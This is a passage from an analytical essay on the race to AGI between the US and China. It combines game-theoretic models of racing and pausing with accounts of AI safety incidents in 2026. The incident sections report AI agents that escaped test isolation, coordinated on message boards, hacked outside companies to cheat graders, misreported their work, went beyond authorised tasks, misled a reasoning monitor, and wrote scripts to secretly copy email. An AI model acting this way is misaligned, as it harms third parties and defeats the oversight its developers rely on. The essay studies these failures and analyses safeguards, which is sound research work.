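The larger difficulty is how much time safety requires. Amodei hopes for a year or two. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. He therefore wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, while the government tries very hard to negotiate. He would have them resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

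Lifland was responding to a second essay, from the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation instead. His most specific proposal was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly better model to improve future ones. According to Lifland's modelling, even a generous version of this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The fourteen-day version that Anthropic adopted as an experiment would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges, but they suggest that the rule would not provide even the extra year that Amodei had hoped for in September.

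His aims on China are also in tension. He wants the United States to slow down while widening its lead through tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, as The New Indian Express pointed out. Both are possible if the controls slow China more than pacing slows America. But they make a deal harder to reach, because China is unlikely to trust a partner that is trying to hold it back. Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that the Global Times dismissed the September essay as a "Cold War playbook". In the second essay he still asked for both talks with China and firm export controls, and he backed three bills to tighten them.

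Bauschard finds a different inconsistency. Amodei says that advanced AI may escape human control when he writes about safety, but mostly assumes that it will obey the Chinese government when he writes about China. The criticism is slightly unfair, because Amodei does say that Chinese projects would run the same risks, and that the projects might dominate democracies if they avoided those risks. But the two dangers call for different policies. The United States should want China to have better safety research and more time if China is likely to lose control of its AI, but fewer chips if China is likely to keep control.

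Amodei agrees with FLI more than he did in 2024. He now wants outsiders inside the companies and legal limits on AI that builds AI, and he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. But he still thinks somebody should build it, and that a democracy should do so first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks whether he would support an indefinite pause that every relevant party joined. If so, his remaining disagreement with FLI is about whether China can be persuaded to join; otherwise, it is about AGI itself.

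## When racing leaves both sides worse off

Tegmark sums up his suicide race argument with a line from the film *WarGames*, in which a military computer concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* objected that the winning move is instead to reach an agreement. Either could be right, depending on how likely a state is to lose control of AGI and how much more likely that becomes when a second state joins the race.

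### Two states, two choices

Suppose two states each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. A state that builds AGI first and keeps control of it gains W, and the other state loses D. If the first state loses control of its AGI, both states lose C. The chance of losing control is p if one state races alone and q if both race. Normally q is higher than p, because competition leaves less time for safety work.

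Take a state whose rival is holding back. Racing alone would bring it (1 − p)W − pC on average, and holding back would bring it 0. It should therefore hold back if

p > W / (W + C)

If W is 10, D is 20 and C is 90, the threshold is 10 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

This condition doesn't include D, so however terrible it would be to live under a victorious rival, that is no reason to race against one that isn't racing. Aschenbrenner's argument from permanent tyranny therefore supports racing only if China might otherwise reach AGI.

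When the rival does race, the state has to compare two bad prospects:

- Racing too: (1 − q)(W − D)/2 − qC
- Holding back: −(1 − p)D − pC

The answer depends on both probabilities, as three cases show:

| Risk if one races (p) | Risk if both race (q) | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5 | 0 | −13.5 | −23.5 |
| 20% | 30% | −10 | 0 | −30.5 | −34 |
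| 20% | 50% | −10 | 0 | −47.5 | −34 |

With risks of 5 and 10 per cent, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get −13.5 each, although each would get 0 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is worth little, because each side gains by breaking it.

With risks of 20 and 30 per cent, each state does best by copying the other, so it wants to keep an agreement if the other does, but not otherwise. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and writers on AI also call it a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

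With risks of 20 and 50 per cent, the state does better by holding back whether or not its rival races. This is the only one of the three cases in which "not to play" is always good advice. The state would rather let its rival race alone, and perhaps win, than raise the chance of disaster for everyone from 20 to 50 per cent.

### The risk that joining in adds

The last two cases differ only in q. A state can't escape the risk its rival is already creating, so it can only decide whether to add to it. Rearranging the two expressions shows that it should hold back against a racing rival only if

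q − p > (1 − p)(W + D) / (2C + W − D)

When p is 20 per cent, the right-hand side is about 14 percentage points. Joining in adds 10 points in the assurance game, too few to make restraint worthwhile, and 30 points in the last case, which is more than enough.

Racing can be the better reply to a rival who is racing even when the total risk is very high. Suppose the rival alone has a 60 per cent chance of losing control, and a second racer would raise the total risk to 65 per cent. Joining the race then has an expected payoff of −60.25, compared with −62 for holding back. A high estimate of the chance of catastrophe is therefore a strong reason for both countries to stop, but a much weaker reason for either to stop alone. If AGI is certain to escape the control of whoever builds it, a state facing a determined racer gets −90 whatever it does. The commenter who wanted an agreement was right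 about that case, which is close to the one Tegmark has in mind.

D matters a great deal once the rival is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Katzke and Futerman point out that on a "realist" view of international relations, a state considers being at an enemy's mercy as bad as human extinction. D would then equal C, and the condition above would require q to be greater than 1. Since that is impossible, no amount of danger would make restraint the better reply. Katzke and Futerman contrast this view with that of the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed whether the first atomic test might vaporise the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

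In a fourth case, the risk is 5 per cent if one state races but 30 per cent if both do. Each state then prefers to race if its rival holds back (a payoff of 5 against 0) and to hold back if its rival races (−23.5 against −30.5). This is the game of chicken, in which each side gains by convincing the other that it will not back down. It is the only case in which loudly announcing an AGI Manhattan Project might persuade China to drop out, though China could make the same announcement.

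This model is much simpler than the real race, in which several countries and companies choose how fast to go as well as whether to go at all. A state might also sabotage a rival's project, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, and a state that could do so would lose less by holding back.

States also act on their own estimates of the risks, which may differ. Suppose American leaders put the risks at 5 and 10 per cent, and Chinese leaders put them at 20 and 30. The Americans will race whatever China does. The Chinese would have kept an agreement, but because the Americans will race, they do better by racing too. Inspections wouldn't help, because the Americans would race even if they were certain that China wasn't. An agreement would hold only if American leaders first came to believe the danger was greater.

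### How much safety racers give up

The best-known formal model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as ability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

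Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't mind who wins when e = 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version, the teams don't know anyone's ability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

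safety = μ / (e × n)

where n is the number of teams. (If the formula gives more than 1, the teams are completely safe.)

When μ is 1, abandoning all precautions is worth as much as the widest possible gap in ability. Two teams that are complete enemies then choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, it is 80 per cent. If two teams are only half as hostile, the chance drops to zero. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because skipping precautions does less to make up for a lack of ability.

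More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous if the two enemies know each other's abilities, with the chance of disaster rising from 50 to 67 per cent. The stronger team always wins in this version, but it has to give up enough safety to stop the weaker one from overtaking it. It can keep a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead allows more caution therefore holds here, although reducing enmity does too.

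When teams know only their own abilities, adding more teams can reduce the danger, but only if ability matters a lot compared with risk-taking. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

Two assumptions limit how far the model applies to an AGI Manhattan Project. It assumes that some team always builds the AI, which rules out an agreement to stop. It also assumes that no team considers a disaster worse than a victory by its bitterest enemy. Racers who think extinction is much worse than Chinese dominance would probably take more care than Armstrong and colleagues predict.

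The political scientist Robert Trager has worked with several co-authors on what these models imply for states. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) reaches a less gloomy result about information than *Racing to the Precipice* does. When states learn about each other's progress, they compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they find they are nearly level. On balance, the paper finds that openness is safer than each state knowing only its own position, unless the race is very "decisive", meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In *Racing to the Precipice* the top score always wins, which is as decisive as a race can be, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

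Overestimating a rival is also dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a state that overestimates its rival's capability invests too much in capability and so increases the risk. Kuiken's precaution of assuming that China might be further ahead than it appears would therefore reduce safety if the assumption is wrong, and he didn't account for that.

The size of the gap also affects what the trailing state does. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard won't use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader, provided that the laggard isn't very capable or the two states are only moderately hostile. That restraint is less dependable between bitter enemies. If they are right, a lead is safest when the other side doesn't feel desperate, but Amodei's talk of military superiority and an "eternal 1991" is likely to make China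 feel that way.

*The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, considers a bargain in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. No outside authority has to enforce it, because each side does better by keeping its word. But when the rewards of being first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too wide nor too narrow. The offer resembles the "carrot" in Amodei's entente strategy, except that the leader asks the laggard only to give up the technology, not to become a democracy as well.

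### Whether an agreement could hold

Recent writers have mostly argued about whether the race between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, uses almost the same payoffs as the model above and finds the same threshold for a mutual pause. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes an assurance game once the chance of catastrophe passes 10 per cent. The post responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who thought the chance would have to be "well north of 50%". That estimate would be right if W were at least as large as C.

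One commenter on the post thought W might be that large, since a winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe for its own purposes. The commenter doubted that politicians reason this way, but suggested they might care about living far longer with superintelligence's help. Someone who values victory that highly would pause only if the chance of catastrophe were much higher.

The philosophy teacher assumes that the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one side races or both do, so joining a race adds no risk. Under that assumption, racing is the better reply to a racing rival unless catastrophe is certain, and the third case in the table can't occur. In a reply to a commenter, the teacher added that the result changes if the loser's AI can also escape, because two racers would then be more dangerous than one. Restraint could then be better whatever the other side did.

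RAND researchers make a similar assumption. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one of them will build AGI. If either accelerates, both pay a cost for the added risk of catastrophe, and they pay the same amount if both accelerate. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

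(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Here A is the value of finishing first, B is the value of finishing second, c is the shared cost, and x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still beats one that accelerates. Suppose that A is 80 more than B and that x is 30 per cent. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, which is worth 16. If c is below 16, both countries accelerate. If c is above 16, mutual caution becomes stable, but mutual acceleration remains stable too, because once one country has accelerated, the other can do so at no extra cost.

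Abraham and colleagues list the fixed cost among their limitations, and say that the strategies would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. They also model a longer contest in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Cooperation can last in this version even when the prize is tempting, because each side can punish the other for cheating, but only if a cautious pace brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is probably still far off. If AGI could arrive in the next round, punishment would come too late. The short timelines that Aschenbrenner and FLI's founders expect would therefore make an agreement harder to sustain, unless the danger alone were enough to sustain it. Philip Root, also writing for RAND, similarly finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that adding cumulative existential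 and systemic risks to his models could create conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They think the dangers of a race would make both governments prefer to avoid one, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. Their text describes an assurance game, but their payoff table, read in the usual way, does not. In the table, a state whose rival races gets 2 for holding back and 1 for racing, so restraint would always be better and no trust would be needed. They probably transposed two entries, since swapping them gives the game they describe.

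Mutual restraint isn't necessarily easy to achieve in an assurance game. With the illustrative payoffs above and risks of 20 and 30 per cent, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 26 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. With risks of 12 and 17 per cent, it is still an assurance game, but the state needs to be about 82 per cent sure. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state could publicly commit to holding back as long as its rival does too. That might be enough in the first case, where a state needs only modest trust in its rival, but the second would require good inspections.

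Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be before each country paused out of self-interest. They assume that the winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it raced and none if it paused. The preprint hasn't been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors, Aguirre and Risto Uuk, are affiliated with FLI.

Their formulas give thresholds for pausing. Suppose the two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure that greater capability will win. Each would join a rival in pausing if loss of control were at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Each would pause even while the rival raced if loss of control were at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, each would pause only if the other did, which makes the situation an assurance game. If the outcome of the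 race is less predictable, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speed then does less to secure victory.

The trailing country is harder to persuade to pause. If the leader would win 73 per cent of the time when both behave alike, it will join a mutual pause once loss of control is about 0.4 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard won't join until that ratio reaches 2.8, because cutting corners would help it more. Until then both countries race, because this leader won't pause alone unless the ratio is at least 4.3. A leader that would win 90 per cent of the time will pause even if the laggard races, once loss of control is about as bad as winning is good. The laggard keeps racing until the ratio reaches about 3.7. Roussel and colleagues call the situation between those values "Subversion", in which a careful leader pauses and a reckless laggard tries to overtake it, as American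 critics of a pause fear China would.

Pausing can be the better reply to a racing rival here because the country that pauses may still finish first, and do so safely. In the evenly matched case, the pausing country wins about 18 per cent of the time, which reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent. Countries that "pause" therefore still build superintelligence, and if both pause, one of them still wins and nothing goes wrong. That is an optimistic assumption for a paper co-written by Aguirre, who doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence.

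Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control over AI as harmful. Their evidence includes expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 international AI safety summit and President Biden's executive order that year, which Trump has since revoked. Experts and voters may well have become more worried, but the model depends on what the people in charge believe.

### When the rival won't wait

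In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finance scholar David Tan (2025) argues that making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter a race that is already under way. In his model, two players are about to deploy AGI, and each compares going first with letting the other go first. The catastrophe would hit both equally in either case, so its severity doesn't affect their choice.

Suppose controlled AGI is worth 100, deploying it subtracts 10, a catastrophe is worth −1,000, and there is an even chance of losing control. Going first is then worth −460 on average and going second −500. Both are large expected losses, but going first is better by 40. If the catastrophe is worth −10,000, the averages are −4,960 and −5,000, and going first is still better by 40. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which players deploy despite an expected loss. This region grows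 as the catastrophe gets worse.

Tan's result is correct given his assumptions, but he leaves out the option that would prevent the disaster. In his model, if one player waits, the other deploys, with the same chance of losing control. In the earlier model's terms, the rival always races and joining in adds no risk. Tan acknowledges that this differs from the RAND report, which concerns countries that haven't yet started to race. His result is a good description of a race that nobody can stop, but it can't establish that countries are in such a race.

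Matters get worse if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a player believes it has a 60 per cent chance of keeping control and its rival only 50 per cent. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, going first is now better by 150, and 100 of that comes from the lives and property the player expects to save by being safer. Tan calls this part the "saviour premium". It grows in proportion to the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AGI have the strongest reason to build it first. He sees this reasoning in Amodei, Musk and Altman. They can't all be the safest, and the race speeds up if each acts believing that he is.

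Tan expects the race to continue even after a serious accident short of extinction, because the winner would still take everything. He therefore proposes giving half the benefits to the side that finishes second, so that neither side gains anything by finishing first. He also proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for the damage. Liability might deter a company, but it could deter a government only if there were a court that both the US and China obeyed.

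Sharing the prize is more promising between states, if the leader can be trusted to share it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that losing the race would also be much less frightening if AGI didn't give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. They add that the case for racing assumes a rival that is already racing or likely to start. If China isn't planning to build AGI quickly, the United States has no urgent reason to race, and Tan's players haven't yet reached the point where waiting is useless.

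## Whether the winner would control what it built

All of these models need a figure for the chance of losing control, and nobody can calculate one. FLI's argument depends on that chance being high. Three claims matter here, and the evidence for them differs greatly:

- Present methods don't reliably control present systems.
- They won't control AGI if developers rush to build it.
- Nobody could control a superintelligence, however long they prepared.

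FLI needs only the claim about rushed AGI to argue against the race. But only the claim about present systems is directly testable, and companies accidentally tested it in 2026.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents set up a message board anyway, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

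The agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The effort was also pointless, because most of the agents already had the answer the test required. Some had read online that the grader would also check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version did not check this.

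Training did restrain some of the agents, and several refused to take part. Another paused because it doubted it had permission to attack an outside company, then continued when a different agent posted "GO".

OpenAI was slow to notice. One team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise what the outage meant. They rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, by which time the agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

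Stuart Russell, who had endorsed Aguirre's essay, called this a "significant loss of control" at a conference in November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI had not fully lost control, because it could still shut the agents down and did so once it understood what was happening. But for eight days after the break-in began, it didn't know there was anything to stop. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control is falling behind what AI can do.

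After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The testers had told the models they had no internet access but had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation.

Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

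An internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real, but in most reruns it kept going. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company from the start but treated the attack as allowed, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise.

The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic has since found one from January that nobody noticed for about seven months. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists a case from May involving a third developer, Google, in which one of its Gemini models broke into three companies, again because of a badly configured test.

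### What the safeguards would have caught

Both companies point out that they were running these models with weaker safeguards than customers get. OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT setup could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test. It also found that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

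The models' aims were narrow too. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond its assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. Fortune quotes a Hugging Face employee who studied the July attack and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

This is reassuring for people who use the released products, but it is less reassuring about a race to AGI, because AGI would exist first inside a laboratory, where staff sometimes turn safeguards off to measure what a model can do. An agent that will attack a stranger's computers to finish an exercise is dangerous even if it has no hostile aims.

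Monitors that read a model's reasoning also depend on that reasoning being candid. When Anthropic tried such a monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it missed the attack because the model's repeated statements that nothing was real misled the monitor too. But Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this behaviour.

OpenAI reacted faster the next time. On 20 September, a research model in training got around a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had told staff to halt the most serious cases within 30 minutes of an alert unless they could show the alert was false. If this was one of those cases, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

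### Whether newer models are easier to control

Anthropic's newer models seem to behave better than Mythos 5. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models misbehaved only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so their rate in a real incident might be lower.

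By contrast, OpenAI's later models carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-5.5 never did so (in a smaller set of tests), while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2 per cent. Astra sometimes continued after testers had told it explicitly what was off limits. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have recognised that it was in a simulation. A more capable model may also complete more attacks because it is better at them, without being more willing to try.

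In September OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after finding it more deceptive than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests the model misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to give up on a hard task, and that OpenAI was struggling to keep that persistence without the model also pushing past its limits. Persistence had also driven the July agents. Companies can't simply train it away, because it is much of what makes an agent worth paying for.

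Both sides can cite this decision as evidence. OpenAI's tests caught the fault before release, and the company gave up a launch because of it. But OpenAI, one of the world's leading developers, had also trained a new model that was worse than the old one at staying within its instructions, and it had to investigate why.

### AGI built in a hurry

None of these systems was AGI. What they show about AGI depends on whether methods of control improve faster than AI systems do, and there is some evidence that the methods could.

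Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 real exercises that models had been able to pass by cheating. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside systems, tampered with its own scoring, and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Before this training, it did nothing so severe. If cheating in training causes much of the misbehaviour, developers have a specific problem to fix.

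AI may also help fix alignment failures. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which Claude devised ways to correct them in AI models, with results the company found encouraging. This is an early version of the plan to have each generation of AI align the next. But the failures were narrower than those in commercial models, and the researchers didn't test whether the corrections would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Corrections that wore off would be of little use in a race, where developers are always training the next model.

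In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report covers the period to 15 July, about a week before Anthropic began the search that uncovered its incidents. Anthropic is also judging its own products. Even if the rating is right, it applies to present models, which couldn't easily do catastrophic damage, whereas the argument about the race concerns models that could.

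Anthropic's account of its own training is the best evidence for FLI on this point. By spring 2026 the company was creating training exercises faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 per cent. Even afterwards, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that flaws of this kind contributed to the incidents.

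Anthropic's tests before release hadn't predicted the incidents either. Nobody had thought to test a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has now added such a test. Engineers in most fields learn from failures this way, which works as long as they survive them. People who think AGI is controllable expect dangerous faults to show up first in weaker systems, as they did in July. Tegmark expects the decisive failure to come before anyone has found the right fix. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a participant in the outside investigation of the July attack called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

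### Superintelligence

The incidents are almost no evidence of whether people could ever control a superintelligence. The people overseeing these agents were inattentive, but the agents weren't cleverer than they were, and better monitoring would have helped. Aguirre argues that control is impossible for systems that would outthink any monitor.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the problem was not clearly on track to be solved. This is a weaker claim than Aguirre's, because a problem that nobody has solved after a few years may still have a solution. But it does mean that anyone who wants to race to superintelligence now is counting on a solution that hasn't been invented.

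### What the experts think

Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over what he called a reckless race. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. They are well informed, but journalists quoted them because they were alarmed.

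In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked a much broader sample, people who had published at leading AI venues, about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results published by Portfolio, gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of about 18 per cent. A year earlier the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the 2024 survey, about a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 25 per cent or more, and nearly half put it below 10 per cent.

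Only 10 per cent of those invited replied, and the sample probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that answers change greatly with the wording of the question and that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. Answers also depend on who is asked. At the Harvard event described in the paper on public views, the audience's median answer was around 50 per cent.

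*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports estimates that 272 experts gave over three rounds. They put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5 per cent, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3 per cent. The literature is also divided. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites both a philosopher's argument that AI could soon disempower humanity and a RAND study of whether it could cause extinction at all.

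The consensus that Tegmark claimed is best supported for present methods. OpenAI itself has written that the industry can't "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* notes. The surveys don't show the same consensus about AGI, because a researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent thinks that people will probably avoid it, whether by controlling AGI, building it slowly or not building it at all.

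The survey figures need adjusting before they are used in models of a race, because they cover every future in which AI might develop, including those in which governments intervene. The chance of losing control in a flat-out race could be much higher than 10 per cent.

Researchers agree more about pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone can want to slow down without believing that disaster is likely, so the survey supports FLI's policy more strongly than its prediction.

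### Whether competition weakens safety

The clearest case of competition weakening a commitment is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions on the company's own work. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's headline was *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals instead, but it doesn't have to stop if it misses one.

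This change fits Aschenbrenner's view that only a country or company with a lead is in a position to be cautious. It fits FLI's view at least as well, since a company that had made safety its selling point decided it couldn't promise to stop while others kept going.

It is harder to show that competition has shortened anyone's testing. Anthropic produced training exercises faster than it could check them. It hasn't said that competition was the reason, though it is hard to think of another. OpenAI blames its missed warnings on poor communication and unclear rules about when to escalate a concern, problems that a company without rivals could also have.

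The companies' actions in 2026 also count against the idea that racers never stop. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training after seeing signs of cheating. In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and in the summer it suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. OpenAI halted training after the Hugging Face attack and again in September. Both companies did this without an agreement obliging their rivals to stop too. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

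These pauses were short, however. The September one lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, whereas Aschenbrenner thinks the leader might need six months. OpenAI used the time to have AI agents attack its defences, and fixed the flaws they found. But on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, disclosed further weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups hadn't verified this.

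The companies also had selfish reasons to stop. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work, and an attack on another company brings lawsuits and investigations. Those incentives are strong when a fault is visible and embarrassing, but they help much less with a fault that nobody has found or one that appears only in a system too powerful to recall.

All of this evidence concerns American companies competing mainly with one another. It doesn't show how a government project would behave if China were close behind. Officials could keep secret the kind of failure that OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain in public, so a government project might face less pressure to stop after one.

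### Evidence that should change minds

METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of incidents like these. According to The Decoder, its questions include whether particular training runs produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes deal with the cause. The outside review of the July attack was much narrower. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, although the agents had first used a message board in May.

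People who fear a rushed AGI would have less reason to worry if developers could predict a new model's faults before training it, and if outsiders confirmed those predictions over several generations of models. It would help even more if models became more obedient as they became more capable, including with safeguards off and in tests they couldn't recognise as tests. Tegmark would probably still ask for a numerical guarantee, but this evidence would make it much harder to argue that AI capabilities are growing faster than developers' ability to control them.

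People who expect to win the race and keep control should worry more if a model broke out while every safeguard was running, if fixes that worked on one generation of models kept failing on the next, or if agents deliberately hid their actions from monitors. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them.

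For superintelligence, the most useful experiments would have people or weaker AI systems try to supervise stronger ones, and measure whether they catch fewer faults as the gap in ability grows. A steep decline in the faults caught would support Aguirre, while a shallow one would be encouraging but couldn't refute him, because he could always say the gap tested was too small.

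## Whether China is racing to AGI and how far behind it is

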